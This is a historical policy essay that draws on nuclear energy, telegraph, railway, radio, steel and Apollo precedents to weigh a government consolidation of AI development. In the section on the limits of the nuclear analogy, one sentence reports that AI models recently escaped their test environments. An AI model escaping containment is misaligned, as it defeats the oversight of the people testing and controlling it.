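| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, and dealers in uranium ore needed a licence | The government kept ownership until 1964 but let licensed companies use the material |
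| Plants | The Commission owned every plant able to make significant amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium | Companies could own and run reactors under licence |
| Patents | Nobody could patent inventions useful only for weapons or for producing these materials | Companies could patent civilian inventions but might have to license important ones to competitors; weapons stayed excluded |
| Information | Data on weapons, production and atomic power was secret unless the Commission released it | Companies could apply for access to civilian data; weapons data stayed secret |

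Patents caused the sharpest argument about property. The Act cancelled existing patents on weapons and on the production of atomic material, with compensation. It also let the Commission force the owners of some other atomic patents to license them. Patent lawyers and business groups objected that nobody would invest in inventions they could not own, and critics in the House thought the clauses came close to socialism. Supporters replied that companies would otherwise collect patents on work that taxpayers had paid for. The House voted to soften the clauses, but the conference committee largely restored them.

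Businesses might have fought the Act harder if they had already been earning money from commercial atomic power, but that was still years away. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide could also make money running government plants under contract. The Act took away future opportunities that companies were unsure they wanted, whereas a similar law for AI would take away existing products and trillions of dollars in market value.

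### Polls from 1945 to 1947

Pollsters often asked Americans about the bomb, but mostly about which countries should control it. None of the atomic questions from the last three months of 1945 collected in *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) dealt with military versus civilian control or government versus business control, the issues Congress fought over for ten months.

In October 1945 Gallup asked whether the United Nations Security Council should control "the secret of making atomic bombs" or the United States should "keep this secret to itself". 71% wanted the United States to keep the secret, and 17% chose the United Nations. Many of those who wanted to keep it must have known it would not stay secret, because 65% said in answer to another question that they expected other nations to develop bombs.

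The wording made a considerable difference. In another version that month, Gallup asked about the United States and England keeping the secret together, and 64% wanted to keep it while 24% preferred the United Nations, according to *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), an MIT thesis that drew on more than 500 surveys.

In September, the National Opinion Research Center had got a very different result by asking how the country should defend itself. In that poll, 43% would rely more on America's "own ability to make better atomic bombs", while 48% would rely on the world organization to stop every country from using them. The question concerned preventing atomic war and did not mention handing anything over.

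By 1947 the same pollsters were asking what people would accept in exchange for international control. The table shows Graham's figures for a question that began "Would you favor international control of atomic energy if it meant that". The remaining respondents had no opinion.

| Condition | February 1947: for / against | October 1947: for / against |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations inspectors could check every country | 67% / 19% | 79% / 14% |
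| America had to stop making atomic bombs | 53% / 33% | 59% / 31% |
| America had to place its atomic factories under an international agency | 51% / 31% | 55% / 33% |
| America had to give the agency all the information it needed | 40% / 44% | 41% / 48% |
| America had to destroy its existing bombs | 39% / 49% | 40% / 52% |

Support varied by almost 40 points depending on what respondents would have to give up, and more were willing to give up the factories than the information. Someone who saw only the inspection question could have concluded that international control was very popular. A poll on "government control of AI" could mislead in the same way if it doesn't specify what the government would take.

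Americans were not generally enthusiastic about state ownership at the time. When Gallup asked in October 1945 whether the government should own various industries, 56% said no for railways, 55% for banks and 49% for coal mines. They were split on electric power companies, with 38% in favour, 39% against and 23% without an opinion. People could evidently oppose nationalizing familiar industries and still leave atomic energy to the government.

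The Cornell study, *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947), helps to explain why. It combined polls with long interviews in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that same summer. Eberhart (1947), summarizing the interviews in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that about 98% of people had heard of the bomb and nearly everyone thought it terribly destructive. But half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

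Only one in seven of the people who were not worried about the bomb argued that it was no threat to America. Most of the others said that they could do nothing about it, that they were too busy, or that it was a job for officials and scientists. "I let the government worry about it," one said. A third of the public could not say roughly what the United Nations was for, and many who opposed United Nations control thought it meant giving the secret to foreigners.

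So the public gave the government a free hand on atomic energy without thinking much about its actions. Consistent with this, Graham found that more than 60% of respondents were satisfied with the government's atomic policy in both 1946 and 1947. This is weak evidence that they consented to the monopoly, since many probably didn't know Congress was creating one. Eberhart thought the calm could vanish quickly if an incident brought the danger close.

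### Why Congress let companies in

The president, the Commission itself and private companies all pressed to open the field. Utilities and manufacturers, including Detroit Edison, Dow Chemical and Monsanto, had been asking since about 1950 to be allowed to build reactors. President Eisenhower announced his Atoms for Peace programme at the United Nations in December 1953, and the Commission had sent Congress draft amendments earlier that year. A civilian industry would help justify the enormous sums the government was spending on weapons. Officials also worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to sell atomic power to the world.

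Democrats who favoured publicly owned electricity fought the bill at length in the Senate in July 1954. They complained that taxpayers had spent billions of dollars on the technology and that private utilities would now profit from it. They wanted the Commission to generate power itself. They won some limits on patents, but the House passed the bill by 231 to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28. Eisenhower signed it on 30 August.

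By 1954, specific companies could expect to gain from change, whereas in 1946 the opponents of state ownership had only a principle to defend. The taxpayers who might lose were numerous and unorganized, and Wilson's theory predicts that a measure with this pattern of gains and losses will usually pass. Tsebelis would point out that Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1953 and 1954, for the first time since 1930.

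Permission to own reactors was not enough for the companies, because accidents at research reactors had made them nervous about lawsuits. In 1957 Congress had to pass the Price-Anderson Act, which limited their liability for a nuclear accident and promised a large amount of government money to victims.

The Commission lasted another two decades. It had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and from the 1960s a growing number of critics accused it of being too lenient with the industry on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants. The 1973 oil crisis then gave Washington a reason to reorganize energy policy as a whole. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the Commission and, from January 1975, divided its work between a safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an agency for energy research and weapons. A single national AI project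 that had to license its own models would face the same conflict of interest.

### France, where the state already owned the power company

France also put atomic energy under state control after the war, but kept it there. General de Gaulle's provisional government created the state atomic agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), by decree on 18 October 1945, three days before the first post-war national election. In April 1946 an elected assembly with a left-wing majority nationalized well over a thousand electricity and gas companies. The former owners received compensation, and most of the electricity business went to a new state company, Électricité de France (EDF).

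State control of the whole field had not unified it, and from then on the main disputes were between state bodies. Historian Gabrielle Hecht's *The Radiance of France* (1998) describes how the CEA and EDF fought through the 1960s over reactor design. The CEA defended a French type that could also supply plutonium for weapons, while EDF's managers came to prefer a cheaper American one. The government decided in EDF's favour in 1969.

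Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, when France imported about three-quarters of its energy. On 6 March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced on television that EDF would start thirteen large reactors within two years. An advisory commission made up mostly of people from the CEA, EDF, the ministries and industry had prepared the plan. Parliament did not vote on the plan, and EDF had already ordered reactors by the time the National Assembly debated nuclear policy in May 1975. France had no general law on nuclear safety and transparency until 2006.

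French scientists protested too. In February 1975, about 400 of them published an appeal in *Le Monde* urging people to refuse reactors near their homes until they understood the risks. Thousands more signed later, but the programme went on. In 1945, the US Congress had nobody to consult except the scientists who had built the technology, whereas the French government could turn to the engineers of EDF and the CEA, who strongly supported the plan.

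Protest then moved to the building sites. At Creys-Malville, near Lyon, EDF and its partners were building Superphénix, a large plutonium-fueled reactor. Tens of thousands of people marched on the site on 31 July 1977. A police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher, and about a hundred other people were injured. Construction continued, and Superphénix closed only after the Greens entered a coalition government in 1997, by which time the reactor had a long record of breakdowns.

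Opponents stopped a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany. When the official inquiry opened in early 1980, local councils refused to take part and residents blocked the roads, so the authorities used vans under police guard as temporary town halls. Around 100,000 people came to a rally that May. François Mitterrand promised to cancel the plant if he became president and did so in 1981, but he kept most of the rest of the nuclear programme. EDF had not begun construction at Plogoff, so the new government lost little by cancelling it.

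French public opinion on nuclear power has shifted several times, but none of these shifts came close to stopping the programme. A 1978 Eurobarometer survey found the French almost evenly split between those who thought nuclear power worthwhile and those who thought its risks unacceptable. By 1982, once many of the reactors were running, supporters had a clear lead. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an Ifop poll for the Greens found 70% in favour of giving up nuclear power, most of them preferring to do so gradually over 25 or 30 years. A TNS Sofres poll for EDF that same month found 55% against the Greens' proposal to give it up. In September 2022, during another energy crisis, Ifop found 65% in favour of new reactors, up from 51% a year earlier.

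Four things helped the French state, though they probably did not matter equally.

The state's prior ownership of EDF seems the most important factor. Messmer did not have to buy a utility or persuade private investors, because EDF would order the reactors and could borrow with state backing. France had nationalized the private utilities in 1946, when they were unpopular and nobody connected the purchase with reactors.

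The oil shock gave the French government its reason to hurry, but it does not fully explain the result, because the United States had the same shock and American utilities cancelled about a hundred reactor orders over the following decade. The utilities had to justify the cost to investors and state regulators as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. In a 1986 comparison of anti-nuclear movements in four democracies, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt emphasized that American opponents could use licensing hearings and courts to cause expensive delays, while French opponents had few ways to intervene other than street protest.

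Agreement among the elite was also unusually broad. The Gaullists and Communists, who disagreed about nearly everything else, both supported the nuclear programme, as did the largest trade union federation, the CGT. The Socialists were divided. Voters who opposed nuclear power therefore had no major party they could rely on to stop it.

Local benefits also helped win some acceptance. Towns with a reactor gained jobs and large payments from the local business tax. Plogoff would have received the same benefits but still refused, so money probably worked best where people were not already determined to oppose a reactor.

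### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Atomic energy began as a government project, whereas AI developed mainly in private companies, so the atomic monopoly is a weaker precedent for consolidating AI than its appeal suggests. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) calls this the crucial difference, since Washington began the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that AI's people, intellectual property and investment are mainly in the private sector, and that it is too late for governments to monopolize the technology's development. "Too late" may be too strong, because governments have nationalized existing industries, as France did with electricity. But those governments had to deal with existing owners, which Congress did not have to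 do when it created the atomic monopoly in 1946.

This also changes the effect of political deadlock. In 1946 it would have left atomic energy under army control, preserving the government monopoly, whereas a deadlock over AI leaves the technology with the companies, so blocking legislation now protects private ownership.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons examined two further differences, one of which is who holds the power. The president alone can order an American nuclear strike, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The chief executives who decide whether to release an AI model have no such mandate and answer to investors. This is an argument for public control, but Gibbons noted that most Americans are also uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons,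 so putting AI under the president might not reassure them.

Gibbons also pointed to a difference in custody. Nuclear states guard their weapons and try to prevent anyone else from using them, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as possible. Ordinary people had never owned plutonium, so a state monopoly on it took nothing from them. An AI project with the same level of security would have to withdraw, or at least stop improving, products that people use every day. Gibbons called for oversight and regulation of every developer, which is closer to the licensing of 1954 than to the state ownership of 1946.

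AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. An article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, argued in September 2026 that the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments had alarmed Washington but were too remote from most people's lives to produce lasting pressure for oversight. The Cornell interviews suggest that even an event on that scale might not be enough to make the public follow the details. In 1946 nearly everyone knew what the bomb could do, but half of them left it to others to worry about.

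## Government takeovers of railways, telegraphs, radio and steel

Some industries, unlike atomic energy in 1946, already had private owners and paying customers when governments tried to take them over. Britain bought out its telegraph companies in 1870 and kept the business for more than a century. The United States took over its railways, telephones and telegraphs during the First World War and returned them all by March 1920. The US Navy asked Congress for a permanent radio monopoly just after the war but did not get one. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized.

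### Britain buys its telegraphs

A few private companies carried Britain's telegrams in the 1860s, and many businesses that relied on them thought the service slow, patchy and expensive. Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been asking the government to buy the companies since 1856, according to *The British State Telegraphs* (Meyer, 1907). The campaign grew in 1865, when the companies jointly withdrew a cheap flat rate between some large cities. The Post Office asked Frank Scudamore, a senior official, to look into a purchase. He reported in 1866 that the state-run telegraphs in Belgium and Switzerland served the public much better. Meyer, an American economist who disliked public ownership, later showed that Scudamore had used incomplete figures, which made British coverage look worse than it was.

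Newspapers also objected to the telegraph companies because the companies gathered news as well as carrying it. George Ward Hunt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons in July 1868 that the companies sent only the news they chose and had threatened customers who would not side with them over the government purchase (recorded in Hansard).

*Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* (Perry, 1980) reports a parliamentary agent's count of the petitions for and against nationalizing the telegraphs. Of the 417 petitions in favour, 297 came from the press and 32 from chambers of commerce. Shareholders sent 329 of the 356 petitions against. Only 24 of the petitions in favour came from the general public, so the dispute was mainly between organized groups of customers and owners.

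The telegraph companies' owners soon stopped fighting the takeover. Disraeli's government first offered them the money they had invested, plus whatever an arbitrator thought fair for future profits and for being forced to sell. They refused, and the government eventually agreed to pay the main companies twenty times their net profits for the year to June 1868. *The Telegraph Act, 1868* also required two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting to approve each sale. Under the Act, a clerk with twenty years' service who got no equivalent job from the Post Office would receive two-thirds of his pay for life.

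Between 25 and 30 interests had petitioned against the bill when it went to a select committee. Under questioning, Scudamore admitted that he had since settled with all but one of them. The banker George Goschen, who sat on the committee, complained that he and his colleagues had to cross-examine the government's witnesses themselves because nobody else was left to do it. This is what Wilson's theory predicts for a generous buyout.

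The cost rose at every stage.

| Date | Figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Scudamore's first estimate | £2.5 million |
| Spring 1868 | Hunt's estimate when the bill came in | about £4 million |
| July 1868 | Hunt's upper limit | £6 million |
| July 1869 | Estimate when Parliament voted the money | £6.7 million |
| Final | Capital actually spent | £10.9 million |

Some of the increase arose because the first estimate, as Perry notes, left out the railways' telegraphs and several small firms. But the government had also agreed to buy before it understood what it was buying. Most telegraph lines ran along railway land on leases that would expire, and the railway companies wanted payment for the rights they would have regained when the leases ended. The government expected to settle with them for £700,000, but Meyer calculated that they got £2 million or more. The last claims were not settled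 until 1879. Extending the network cost another £2.1 million, and pensions cost £940,000.

Investors saw early on that the terms were good. One MP told the Commons that shares in the Electric and International, the largest company, rose from £132 in January 1867 to £255 in July 1869. Another MP, Robert Torrens, tried to send the second bill, which provided the money, back to committee on 26 July 1869 but lost by 148 votes to 23, according to Hansard. Even the new Chancellor, Robert Lowe, said he washed his hands of the price, but both parties had committed themselves and the newspapers were waiting.

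The monopoly caused more trouble than the purchase. In 1868 the government said it didn't need one, and the select committee voted 6 to 1 against it. A year later the new Postmaster General, Lord Hartington, wanted one because the Post Office was going to charge the same price everywhere, so a competitor could undercut it between big cities and leave it with the unprofitable villages. Hunt, now in opposition, preferred a bill that limited the monopoly to seven years, so that Parliament could review the service and make room for new inventions. Hartington moved to delete the limit, and the UK Parliament's *Telegraph Act 1869* has none. John Walter, an MP who also owned *The Times*, warned against monopolizing a science still "in its infancy". The monopoly later turned out to cover telephones and wireless telegraphy, neither of which existed commercially in 1869.

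A few opponents raised fears that would sound familiar today. According to Punch, George Leeman, an MP who spoke for the telegraph companies, said the government would read people's messages and resist improvements in electrical science. The magazine answered that the companies never introduced any improvements. Parliament made it a crime for staff to disclose a telegram. Goschen said his constituents in the City of London trusted the government with their messages more than they trusted company directors.

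Telegraph service improved for most users after the Post Office took over in February 1870. The Post Office charged a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country. Some inland messages had previously cost two shillings. The number of telegraph offices in London rose from 95 to 334 within a year. The number of telegrams rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80.

Taxpayers did much worse. Scudamore had promised a profit, but in 1900–01 the telegraphs lost about £238,000, plus £295,000 in interest on the purchase. Perry blames a larger and better-paid workforce and an absurdly low rate for press messages. Parliament had also halved the basic charge in the 1880s against the government's wishes. The newspapers that had campaigned for the purchase benefited greatly, as did the staff, who became a political force. According to the telegraph clerks' union, nearly 450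 of the 670 MPs elected in 1906 had promised before the election to support an inquiry into postal workers' pay.

Despite all this, the state kept the telegraphs until Margaret Thatcher's government privatized British Telecom in 1984.

The telegraph companies nearly stopped investing once a purchase seemed likely, and Torrens also accused them of skimping on repairs. A frontier AI developer that expected a takeover might similarly delay building data centres, which would be a problem for a government trying to win an AI race. The price formula would also be hard to reuse. Twenty times the previous year's profits was generous to an established telegraph company, but most of an AI company's value lies in future profits, so its shareholders would probably call the same formula confiscation.

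### Railways and wires in the First World War

American railways jammed in the winter of 1917. War freight was heading for the same few Atlantic ports, loaded wagons had nowhere to unload, and the companies did not pool their lines well enough to clear them. On 26 December President Wilson announced that the government would take control of the railways on 28 December, using a power from a 1916 army spending law. He put his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, William McAdoo, in charge of more than two million workers.

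Burns stresses in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the railways and never took title to them. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 set the rent at each company's average operating income over the three years to June 1917, roughly $900 million a year in all. It also required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. Regulators had been holding rates down while costs rose, so a guaranteed income looked attractive, and railway shares jumped on the news of the takeover.

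McAdoo ran the railways as one system. He cut duplicate passenger trains, merged ticket offices and sent freight by the most convenient route, whoever owned the track. The government also had more than 100,000 standardized wagons built, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. But he gave the workers large pay rises, and in June 1918 he raised freight rates by about a quarter and passenger fares to three cents a mile. Passengers now paid more for fewer, more crowded trains. The government had still lost more than $1 billion on the railways by the time it returned them.

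A month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years. *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* explains his reasoning: the government had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 under its war powers, and 21 months was too short to plan and carry out anything comparable in peacetime. The argument was sensible, but few in Congress were receptive. Republicans had just won both houses, shippers disliked the higher rates, and the owners wanted their property back. Wilson himself told Congress he had no firm view on what to do.

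The railway unions' lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railways with public bonds and lease them to a new corporation. Workers, managers and the US president would each choose five of its fifteen directors, and employees would share any surplus equally with the government. Plumb wanted to compensate owners only for the money they had actually invested, which he thought was much less than the companies claimed. The big railway brotherhoods campaigned hard for the plan, and in 1920 the American Federation of Labor endorsed government ownership of the railways over the objections of its president, Samuel Gompers. A Tennessee congressman had introduced the plan as a bill in August 1919, but it never reached a vote of the full House.

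The Plumb Plan frightened nearly everyone outside the unions. The government had paid railway owners during wartime control, but under Plumb's proposal to keep the government in the railways, they would have lost both control and a good part of their claimed capital. Shippers expected a board with so many employees on it to raise wages and pass on the cost. In 1919, a year of huge strikes and a red scare, opponents easily described a railway partly run by its workers as Bolshevism.

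Congress returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920 under the Transportation Act, which the House passed by 250 to 150 and the Senate by 47 to 17. According to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, the government guaranteed the companies' profits for another six months. The Act also told regulators to set rates that would give the companies a fair return, and Joy (2021), in *On the Transportation Act of 1920*, describes the anger of people who had to pay the higher charges that followed. The government had stopped running the railways but regulated them more closely than before the war. This partly fits Higgs's account of crises, although the government gave up its most drastic power, direct operation.

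Telephones and telegraphs were in a much less obvious crisis. In July 1918 Congress passed a resolution letting the president take over any telephone, telegraph, cable or radio system for the duration of the war. The Evening Star's *American Telegraph Control* (1918) reported that a threatened telegraph strike was one reason for the request for this power. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had another reason, having wanted the Post Office to own the wires for years. He later sent Wilson a paper arguing for it. Burleson took control on 1 August 1918, about three months before the fighting ended.

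AT&T, the largest company, cooperated. Burleson agreed to cover its interest and dividends and let it keep collecting fees from its local companies. Clarence Mackay, who ran the smaller Postal Telegraph and its sister cable company, fought Burleson in court and in the newspapers until Burleson removed him from managing his own telegraph lines in March 1919. The government had taken the undersea cables in November 1918, around the time of the armistice, which made the wartime justification hard to believe.

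Customers noticed their telephone bills rising. About a month after taking over, Burleson introduced a nationwide charge for connecting a telephone, and in January 1919 he raised long-distance rates by about 20%. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) points out that consumer prices were rising by about 17% a year, so private companies would have needed increases too. But asking each state's regulators would have taken them longer. Several states sued to regain their power over rates. On 2 June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Kansas v. Burleson* and a companion case from South Dakota, holding that wartime federal control overrode state regulation.

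Burleson's handling of the workforce was worse. Telephone operators in New England waited months for an answer to their pay claim, and on 15 April 1919 some 8,000 of them, mostly young women, walked out in every New England state except Connecticut. Hunter (1919), in *The Telephone Strike*, a report in a radical union magazine, said telephones were dead for six days except for a small emergency service for police and fire. The operators won a raise. Hunter blamed Burleson's red tape, and so did a student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, which called the operators' demands fairly moderate, so criticism of him extended beyond the radical labour press. Operators and electrical workers on the Pacific coast went on strike in June, partly against the wishes of their union's leaders, according to IBEW 1245's *The 1919 Telephone Strike*.

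Congress ordered the return of the wires in the summer of 1919, and the companies regained them on 1 August, exactly a year after losing them. Broadband Breakfast attributes the return to higher rates and a public that had turned against government control. That explanation is fair, but the legal authority covered only the war, so Burleson would have needed a new law to keep control even if the service had been excellent. AT&T kept many of the rate increases.

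### The Navy's bid for radio

Radio is the closest of these cases to AI because it was a young technology with military uses and worrying foreign competition. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over 53 commercial stations and shut down nearly all the others, according to Reason. Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, had written to Wilson on 30 March proposing that the government buy and run some stations in peacetime too.

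The Navy gave two main reasons for wanting to keep control of radio. Daniels argued that one operator had to run all the stations because they interfered with each other. Naval officers also feared Britain, which already dominated the world's undersea cables. The main American radio operator was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) begins its account of the Navy's monopoly bid with British efforts to dominate radio.

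In December 1918, a House committee held hearings on a bill to put radio under permanent naval control. The commercial companies opposed it, and so did thousands of amateurs, who had built their own sets before the war and had been off the air since the Navy silenced them. The amateurs had no company to sell, so compensation offered them nothing, and they flooded Congress with letters. William Greene, a Republican on the committee, remarked that he had never before heard that one person needed to own all the air in order to breathe. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels also had to admit that he had already bought most of American Marconi's smaller stations with Navy money, without asking Congress.

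The committee shelved the bill in January 1919. Republicans had won both houses two months earlier, and Howeth supposed that Wilson must have realized then that Daniels would fail. This is plausible, since Republicans were unlikely to hand a whole industry to a Democratic administration that had just bought part of it without permission.

The Navy then got much of what it wanted without an act of Congress. General Electric made the best long-distance transmitters and was about to sell some to Marconi. Naval officers persuaded the company not to sell, and encouraged it to buy American Marconi from its British parent. The College of New Jersey's *RCA* describes the result, the Radio Corporation of America, founded in October 1919 as a private American monopoly on radio technology. RCA's rules limited foreigners to a fifth of its stock and allowed a naval officer to attend board meetings and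 speak for the government. American Marconi's shareholders received shares in the new company.

This case closely fits Cheng and Katzke's prediction that governments will prefer control without ownership. The Navy did not need to own radio to keep it out of British hands. RCA also suggests that resistance to a state monopoly may not extend to a private one with official backing, at least at first. The Justice Department did not sue RCA and its corporate owners under the antitrust laws until 1930.

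### Truman and the steel mills

Truman's seizure of the steel industry began with a dispute over wages and prices during the Korean War. The steelworkers' contracts expired on 31 December 1951, but they agreed to keep working while a federal board considered their pay. In March 1952 the board recommended a settlement, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. According to HistoryCentral's *1952 Court Rules Steel Seizure Illegal*, the companies wanted a much larger price increase than the government would allow. The union set a strike for 9 April, and the evening before, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the industry.

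Little changed at the mills. The companies' managers stayed in their jobs and took instructions from Sawyer, so customers could keep buying steel from the people they knew. But the owners' lawyers went to court at once, because the order set no compensation and the owners expected Sawyer to grant the pay rise without letting them charge enough to cover it.

Truman's steel seizure drew fierce criticism. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022), the New York *Daily News* ran the headline "Truman Does a Hitler", and the president of Weirton Steel made the same comparison. The magazine itself had accused Truman of "pseudo dictatorship" in 1952. Some members of Congress called for impeachment. Truman was already unpopular, with Gallup measuring his job approval at 23% in January and 22% in another poll that winter, the lowest it had ever recorded for a president. Those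 ratings came before the seizure and reflected the war, inflation and corruption scandals, so they don't measure opinion of the seizure. But they help explain why legislators saw little risk in attacking it.

Judge David Pine ruled against the government on 29 April 1952, and the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, went straight to the Supreme Court. On 2 June the justices decided against Truman by 6 to 3. Franklin Roosevelt and Truman had appointed all nine, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him.

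Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorized this seizure. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had also considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, but decided against it. The Constitution did not authorize the seizure either. The president's command of the armed forces did not include taking over private mills at home to keep them running, and his duty to carry out laws did not let him make laws.

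Lower courts and lawyers have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Jackson thought the steel seizure fell in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such a strike, including an 80-day court-ordered delay under the Taft-Hartley Act, which Truman had chosen not to use.

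Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for the three dissenters that the country was at war, that steel was essential to the war, and that earlier presidents had acted first and gone to Congress afterwards. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and offered to accept whatever it decided. Congress took no action, and the majority did not treat its silence as permission.

The workers walked out as soon as Truman returned the mills and stayed out for nearly eight weeks. Truman asked Congress for the legal power to seize the mills, but Congress asked him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead, and he refused. The strike ended in July with a raise for the workers and a price increase of about $5.20 a ton, less than half of what the companies had originally demanded.

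*Youngstown* would make it risky for a president to consolidate AI alone, though it would not stop Congress from doing so. The risk would be greater if Congress had already passed a milder law dealing with frontier developers. A president would therefore look for a statute to rely on, most obviously the Defense Production Act.

### Why only one takeover lasted

| Case | Payment to owners | Wartime | What users noticed | Legislature | Result |
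|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraphs | Twenty times annual profits | No | Lower charges, many more offices | Two Acts | State ownership until 1984 |
| US railways | Rent based on past earnings | Yes | Higher rates, fewer trains | Existing law, then a new Act | Returned March 1920 |
| US telephones and telegraphs | Guaranteed income for AT&T | Yes | Higher rates, strikes | Joint resolution | Returned August 1919 |
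| US radio | Purchase of stations | Just over | Amateurs off the air | Committee shelved the bill | Private monopoly, RCA |
| US steel | None set | Yes | Little until the strike | No approval | Returned June 1952 |

Large owners cooperated wherever they were offered good compensation. The telegraph companies, the railways and AT&T all accepted takeovers that paid them, while the steel companies sued over one that did not. Compensation worked less well on smaller competitors such as Mackay and did nothing for the radio amateurs. In AI, the amateurs' nearest equivalents are probably academics, small start-ups and people who release models for free, and a government would find their consent much harder to buy than Anthropic's.

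War made takeovers easier to begin but harder to keep. Wilson could take control of the railways within two days because Congress had already given him the power, but only for wartime. After the armistice, McAdoo and Burleson needed new legislation to keep control, while their opponents only had to wait. Britain's telegraph Act had no end date, so critics would have needed a majority to repeal it. In Tsebelis's terms, Hartington's deletion of the seven-year limit may have protected the state telegraphs more than anything Scudamore achieved with them. A sunset clause would similarly make a national AI project easier to pass and, later, easier for its opponents to end.

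Service quality is harder to judge. British users got lower prices and kept the state system, while American users got higher prices and went back to private companies, but prices in the United States were soaring anyway. The British telegraphs also lost money for decades without losing political support, because users noticed the shilling telegram and hardly anyone noticed their share of the deficit.

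Five cases are too few to show how much each of at least four plausible explanations mattered. Only Britain combined peace, full purchase, better service and a permanent law, so any of these could explain its success. The American cases from 1917 to 1920 are not really separate tests either, because they shared a president, a war and a change of party control in Congress. Evidence about public opinion is also thin. Gallup did not start polling until the 1930s, so for four of the five cases we have only petitions, newspapers and elections, all of which overrepresent people who felt strongly.

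The choice of cases probably exaggerates the resistance, too. People remember the steel seizure because it ended in a major constitutional ruling, and the Navy's bid because it led to RCA. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes earlier seizures of companies in the two world wars as "broadly tolerated". Its example of a contested seizure stands out mainly because thirty soldiers marched into the Chicago headquarters of the mail-order firm Montgomery Ward in 1944, after management refused to recognize a union. The government took over dozens of factories during the Second World War with much less opposition, and returned most of them to their owners once the labour dispute was over. A fair estimate of how often Americans resist government control would have to include those seizures.

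## State plans for spaceflight, satellites, encryption and 5G

Governments can also lead or control a technology without seizing companies. The United States tried this at least four times between 1961 and 2018. It landed men on the Moon, although many taxpayers thought the programme cost too much. It set up a private company, Comsat, to run communications satellites after some senators demanded public ownership. A plan to sell telephones with encryption chips whose keys the police could obtain failed within a few years. A plan for a government-built 5G network lost almost all chance of going ahead within two days of leaking.

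### Apollo and the polls

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA ran the resulting programme, Apollo, but companies such as Boeing, Grumman and North American Aviation built most of the hardware under contract.

In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, the historian Roger Launius (2003) found that polls by Gallup, Harris and others gave little support to the many people who now remember Apollo as enormously popular. The table combines his figures with one from Gallup on being first to the Moon.

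| Date | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 to 1970 | Whether people favoured government spending to send astronauts to the Moon | A majority opposed it in nearly every poll; more than half favoured it only in October 1965 |
| Throughout the 1960s | Whether the government was spending too much on space | 45–60% said yes |
| 1965 | Whether America should do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first on the Moon | 39% said yes |
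| Summer 1965 | What should happen to the space budget | 33% wanted to cut it, 16% to increase it |
| About the start of 1969 | The same | 40% wanted to cut it, 14% to increase it |
| July 1969, at the first landing | Whether Apollo was worth the cost | 53% said yes |

The two 1965 questions about going to the Moon suggest that fewer people expressed support when the question mentioned unlimited cost. The New Atlantis notes that pollsters in the 1960s changed their wording from one survey to the next, and says opponents were a plurality but only sometimes a majority. Launius describes stronger opposition, but neither account shows that Apollo was popular.

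Americans have since become more accepting of the space programme's cost. In May 2019, AP-NORC's *Space Exploration* (2019) found that 60% thought the programme's benefits had justified its cost, while 38% did not. However, most of those people never paid for Apollo, and the question covered the whole space programme. Answers about cost may also rest on overestimates. In 1997, people guessed on average that NASA received 20% of the federal budget, when it received less than 1%. Even at its peak in 1966, NASA's share was about 4.4%.

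Apollo survived because the politicians who funded it wanted to beat the Soviet Union. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, "I am not that interested in space", and said that only the race could justify spending so much. Launius concluded that such a programme needs active agreement from political leaders but only acquiescence from the public.

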